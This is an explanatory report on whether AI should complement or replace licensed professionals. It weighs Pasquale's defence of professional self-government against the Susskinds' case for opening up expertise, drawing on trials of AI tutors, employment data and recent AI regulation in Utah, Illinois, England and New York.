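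The jobs that AI may already be reducing are mostly in clerical work and sales. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that 18 occupations the bureau considers exposed to AI lost 0.2 percent of their jobs in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Customer service representatives and certain secretaries and salespeople had the largest losses.

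On employment, the record has favored Pasquale so far, but the Susskinds expected redeployment rather than mass unemployment in the medium term, and the long run they describe hardly begins before 2035. Jobs can also survive for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, including laws that reserve legal and medical work for licensed people. Total employment in an occupation can stay steady while its makeup changes, for instance if firms keep their senior lawyers and hire fewer beginners.

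### Tutors and teachers

The Susskinds also had high hopes for massive open online courses, university courses that anyone can join over the internet. Pasquale said in 2016 that enthusiasm for them had stalled, and he was right that the courses would not displace ordinary teaching. AI tutors are a more serious test, because they can respond to what a particular student has misunderstood.

Three randomized trials had very different results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with its Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The gain exceeded a typical year's progress there, and stronger students gained most. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the Khan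 Academy learning site with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and much like those from the site alone. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

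The Sierra Leone trial is good evidence for Pasquale's view that AI can help a professional do better work. It can't show how much of the gain depended on the teachers, because no group used the tutor without them. The Tennessee trial mostly shows that providing a tutor doesn't make children use it, and getting them to use it is part of a teacher's job. The trial is little evidence of what would happen if they did. The university result should worry anyone who wants to hand a course over to software, but that trial didn't test replacement either, because the students still had their instructors. To test replacement, researchers would have to give some students a tutor and less teaching, then compare them with students taught in the usual way.

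The result from Sierra Leone is also relevant to the Susskinds' hope of spreading expertise more widely. Many more children could have this kind of tutor than could have a private human one. But if the stronger students keep gaining the most, the gap within each class will widen even as everyone learns more.

### Forecasts for the 2030s and beyond

Richard Susskind expects most AI systems to need no human supervision by the early 2030s, though he thinks a few of the best lawyers might still find work in critical cases. Rose reports that Susskind also believes many elite law firms privately see AI as a way to raise profits while keeping their traditional structure, in which many junior lawyers work under a few partners. That would help explain why job figures have changed so little even though the technology has changed so much.

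His claim that a human supervisor will more often make the results worse already has some support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4, then a leading AI model. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference too small to mean much. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could use it had access to better answers but often failed to use them. However, they had little training in working with the model, and people may learn when to defer to it.

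Other forecasters give much later dates, though for a harder milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens within the century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. This doesn't contradict Susskind, since a system could draft most wills and leases without supervision in 2032 and still fall short of the best trial lawyers, surgeons' advisers or diplomats fifteen years later. But if the panel is right, there will still be professional work that AI can't do as well as top professionals well after it has taken over most routine work.

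Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, expects something close to this. *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026), a Legal Futures report, describes a speech in which he predicted that the number of lawyers needed for a given amount of work may fall sharply. The AI would then be supervised by a smaller "expert cadre" who would need more training than lawyers get today. He would consider letting AI make the first decision in low-value civil disputes, with a human court able to review it, but he regards serious criminal cases as very different.

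Sales worries that firms will stop producing people who can supervise AI. Junior lawyers learn judgment by reading fifty cases to find the few that matter, or by drafting a note for a senior colleague to criticize, and AI takes over these tasks first. He suggests some lawyers may have to do part of their training without AI. A firm that pays for this will have wasted some money if Susskind is right about the early 2030s. But if he is wrong, a firm that has stopped training juniors may have nobody who can tell when the AI has made a mistake, and it will need years to train someone.

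## Should licensed professions keep control of expert work?

Licensing laws can keep people in professional jobs even after software can do the work. Pasquale defends many of these laws and wants similar protections for more workers. The Susskinds think that professionals' exclusive rights now keep useful knowledge from people who need it. Both sides regard licensing as a political choice. The Susskinds reject technological determinism and write that the use of technology in the professions is largely "in our own hands".

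### Why Pasquale defends self-government

Pasquale's case starts with whom professionals answer to. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, he wrote that they work mainly with clients or patients, "not for bosses or shareholders". That description is no longer very accurate, since many doctors now work for hospital chains and many lawyers work for a single company, but the argument can hold without it. If a hospital tells a doctor to discharge patients too early, the doctor has a duty to refuse, and risks losing the license if he or she complies. Engineers at a medical software company may care just as much about patients, but they have no license to lose if they give in to the sales department.

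Pasquale takes the wider argument from Eliot Freidson, an American sociologist of the professions. Freidson compared three ways of controlling work. In a market, customers control it through what they will pay for, and in a bureaucracy, managers control it. In a profession, the workers set the standards, decide who may join and judge each other's mistakes. Pasquale concludes that professionalism restrains both markets and managers. A patient may want antibiotics for a cold, and a manager may want shorter appointments, but medical standards give the doctor a reason to resist both. The obvious weakness is that professionals may be too forgiving of each other's mistakes.

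Pasquale also argues that people can't challenge secret commercial software as they can challenge a licensed person. A patient can ask a doctor for reasons, complain to a licensing board or sue, but companies often treat their data and code as trade secrets. Pasquale imagines a traffic camera that automatically takes the fine from a driver's account, with no right of appeal. That would be unjust, but a legislature could fix it by adding an appeal and keeping the camera. Software can also be easier to test than a person, because an investigator can run the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time. The investigator needs access, which Pasquale has also asked for. In Robohub's *Automation should complement professional expertise, not replace it* (2016), he wrote that doctors should be able to inspect the data that go into medical software and restrict where it is used.

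### The first new law of robotics

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, Pasquale proposes four rules for people who build robots and AI. The first is that these systems should complement professionals, not replace them. They also should not counterfeit humanity or intensify arms races, and they must always identify their creators, controllers and owners.

The first rule allows a good deal of automation. Pasquale is happy to have robots cut meat, and he wants machines to take over dangerous or degrading work if the people who do it now get fair compensation and help moving to other work. He wants to protect jobs that "are, or ought to be, fulfilling vocations", which include far more than medicine and law. In *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, a 2020 interview with Vaheesan, he proposed professionalizing home health care and asked how nurses could get job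 security like that of professors.

Pasquale's book also describes a different bargain from the Susskinds' grand bargain. *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, Squitieri's review of the book, quotes Pasquale as saying that professionalism gives workers "some say in the organization of production" and imposes duties to the common good in return. In the Susskinds' version, society grants professions exclusive rights in exchange for expertise, so a cheaper source of expertise weakens the case for those rights. Pasquale thinks society also gets workers who have obligations to the public and some power over their workplace, neither of which better software provides.

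Pasquale also wants expertise to stay spread among many people. A central algorithm might schedule a multiplication lesson for the afternoon, but a teacher who sees that the children are restless in unusually warm weather would move it. Teachers make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones, and their colleagues may notice. An error in a central algorithm could affect every classroom at once.

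Governments could enforce the first rule in several ways. Licensing law can require a doctor to approve each prescription. Liability law can make a company pay when its system hurts someone, and the fourth rule helps the victim find out whom to sue. Health insurers can refuse to pay for a scan that only software has read. But liability and reimbursement protect professionals only while human involvement improves results or saves money. If software alone makes fewer mistakes, hospitals will reduce their liability by removing the doctor, and insurers will pay less. The doctor would then stay only if the law required one.

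Many such requirements already exist. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) lists rules that require a person to make a decision, be present or take responsibility, including one that requires two crew members on American freight trains. Rinehart reports that seven states passed laws in the past year requiring human involvement in insurers' decisions about coverage or reimbursement. He thinks these rules limit how far AI will transform the economy, while Pasquale would probably consider many of them good policy.

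Squitieri complained that Pasquale gave little detail about who would enforce the new laws and relied too much on federal regulators, although American states have a critical role in regulating professions. In *Humanizing Automation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who admired the book, also asked which agencies would act, and with what deadlines and penalties.

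### Who would be the new gatekeepers?

The Susskinds argue for opening up expert work mainly on moral grounds, because they think most people can't afford good professional help. Once knowledge can be shared online, they see less reason for professions, "or indeed any individual or institution", to control access to it. A rule that only lawyers may give legal advice protects people who would otherwise hire someone incompetent. But it may also remove the only help available to people who can't afford a lawyer, for whom an AI system could be much better than nothing even if it is worse than a good lawyer.

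Pasquale argued that proprietary systems would bring "intellectual feudalism", with a few very rich people controlling more and more of human life. He thought the Susskinds' program would suit Wall Street and Silicon Valley. This is unfair to their aims, since in their 2018 paper they warn that large technology companies or internet providers might replace the professions as gatekeepers and build new barriers, which they call "a significant threat".

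The charge is more plausible as a prediction. Someone who wants free legal information today may well ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each belongs to a single company, which can raise the price, change the answers or withdraw the service. Unlike licensed professions, these companies can't make it illegal for anyone else to give advice. But the Susskinds identify the danger in their paper without proposing a rule to prevent it, while Pasquale at least tries to provide such rules in his book.

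### Would AI make justice cheaper?

Pasquale wrote that the American legal system worsens inequality because of "uneven access to resources for advocacy, not lack of automation". He would worry about anyone who used an app to sue a major corporation, because the company's human lawyers would probably outmaneuver them. He suggested governments could instead tax the wealthy to give poor people access to human experts.

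Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, partly support this view. They argue that clients want results, such as a favorable settlement, which in a lawsuit often depend on doing better than the other side. Suppose two opposing companies each pay $30,000 for 100 hours of legal work, and AI lets their lawyers do the same work in 50 hours. Each company could save $15,000. But if one uses the spare 50 hours to file more motions, the other has to answer them. Both may end up paying $30,000 again, with the same chance of winning.

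Something like this may have happened when documents became digital. Searching became easier, but there was far more to search, and lawyers could demand or hand over huge numbers of files to wear down the other side. Fortune 200 companies' average litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence doesn't establish how much of this increase came from digitization. They also expect judges to become a bottleneck, because AI can produce more filings than judges have time to read.

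Their paper disagrees with Pasquale on licensing, treating laws against the unauthorized practice of law as one of the main barriers to cheaper legal help. Debt collection is an example. The number of American debt collection lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. More than 70 percent of defendants lose because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. New York created a simple response form, but defendants still have to decide whether to invoke "laches", the defense that the other side waited unfairly long to sue. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in the form and went to court to make sure this was legal. A federal judge protected the program, but an appeals court removed the protection.

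A chatbot can easily explain "laches", and doing so would be unlikely to start an arms race, since most defendants in debt collection cases currently don't contest them. Debt collectors already use technology to buy debts and file lawsuits cheaply. Pasquale's contrast between unequal resources and lack of automation therefore doesn't hold here, because automation is one of the resources that only the collectors have.

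His alternative, paying for human help, would be expensive. Curl and colleagues put all American funding for civil legal aid at about $2.7 billion. Divided among 4 million debt defendants, that is $675 each, enough for about two and a half hours of help at the average rate they cite of $260 an hour. This might be enough to answer a simple lawsuit, but it would leave nothing for evictions, divorces or anything else.

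Two states have tried loosening the rules. Utah let some organizations apply for waivers from its rules on unauthorized practice and law firm ownership, and Arizona dropped its restrictions on who may own law firms. Utah's regulator received only 20 complaints, but the state later tightened its entry requirements, and the number of authorized organizations fell from 39 to 11 over three years. Arizona's grew from 19 to 136 in the same period. Curl and colleagues regard the early results as largely positive. But the small number of complaints is weaker evidence than it looks, because clients often can't tell good legal work from bad even afterward, as their own paper explains.

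### Can professionals regulate themselves?

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a Vanderbilt law professor who wrote *The Licensing Racket*, thinks licensing boards are a large part of the problem. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she points out that members of each profession mostly run its boards. She says they know their field very well but aren't experts in how regulation affects the public.

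One of Allensworth's examples comes from Tennessee, where installing alarms used to require a license. A programmer was selling AI that could recognize the faces of known sex offenders at schools, and the alarm board decided this was close enough to installing an alarm to require a license. Getting one would have taken months, and competitors caught up in the meantime. Allensworth expects generative AI to force similar arguments about what counts as practicing law. She hopes much of the work that now requires a lawyer will stop requiring one.

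Pasquale had responded to this kind of criticism in the 2020 interview, more than four years before Allensworth made these remarks. He said that critics of licensing want to level workers down, while he wants to level them up. He also conceded that a teacher who opposes educational AI only to keep a salary has no good argument. His position is a reasonable defense of workers, but it doesn't help the customer who pays more because a board has kept out a competitor.

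A state could keep licenses but give most of the seats on each licensing board to patients, clients and experts in regulation. That would answer much of Allensworth's objection. It would also take away much of the self-government that Pasquale defends, so he would have to decide whether he cares more about licensed people doing the work or about professionals making the rules.

### What governments have chosen

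Regulators in Utah, Illinois and England have recently made very different choices.

| Measure | Who may act | Who is accountable | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's prescription trial (2026) | AI, with less review by doctors at each stage | Mainly the company | Pasquale at first, the Susskinds later |
| Illinois's therapy law (2025) | Licensed therapists, with AI in a supporting role | The therapist | Pasquale |
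| England's approval of Garfield.Law (2025) | An AI-based law firm | Named solicitors and the firm | A mixture of both |

Utah is testing an exception to Pasquale's first rule by letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not treat these renewals as unlicensed practice. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, if that doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Doctronic is responsible for running the system, and patients who are harmed can still sue the company. The system must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and which company is behind it, in line with Pasquale's fourth rule.

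The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the trial's three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews each one soon afterward. In phase three, doctors check only a random sample. The system can't start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

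Eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical board asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused, pointing out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, made an argument close to Pasquale's when he told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability".

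The board may be comparing the AI with an ideal doctor. Doctronic says in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, whereas its system has to ask about side effects, allergies and other drugs every time. After about three months, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so this record can't show how safe the system would be without them.

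Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of the roughly 190 drugs in Utah's Doctronic trial low risk. But in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use. In October 2026, nine months after announcing the trial, Utah approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month and includes three stages of review by doctors. The price shows the appeal of the Susskinds' program, and the quick expansion gives some support to Mello's warning.

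Illinois took the opposite approach with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy there. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions by itself. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The law comes close to enacting Pasquale's first rule, and it has the drawback the Susskinds would predict, since nobody may offer AI therapy to people who can't afford a therapist. Those people can still confide in a general chatbot, which has none of a therapist's duties.

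The English approach puts AI inside a licensed firm. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The client has to approve each step, the system may not suggest case law, and named solicitors are accountable for what it produces. This arrangement provides the cheap, automated legal help the Susskinds want and keeps a person who can lose a license, as Pasquale wants. But Garfield.Law works for creditors, so if it succeeds, more people will face debt claims and need cheap legal help themselves.

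New York is considering a broader restriction, *Senate Bill S7263A*, which would make companies liable for damages when their chatbots impersonate licensed professionals. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot claiming to be a doctor should face the same standard as a person who does so. However, Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* explains that the bill also covers any "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it. A company could therefore be liable if its chatbot explained "laches" to a debtor, even if the chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer.

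Curl and colleagues describe a narrower law, proposed by Joseph Avery and others, under which only licensed lawyers could call themselves lawyers or represent clients in court. Anyone else, including an AI company, could provide other legal services and would be open to lawsuits for negligence. New York's bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, and it will lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature passes it.
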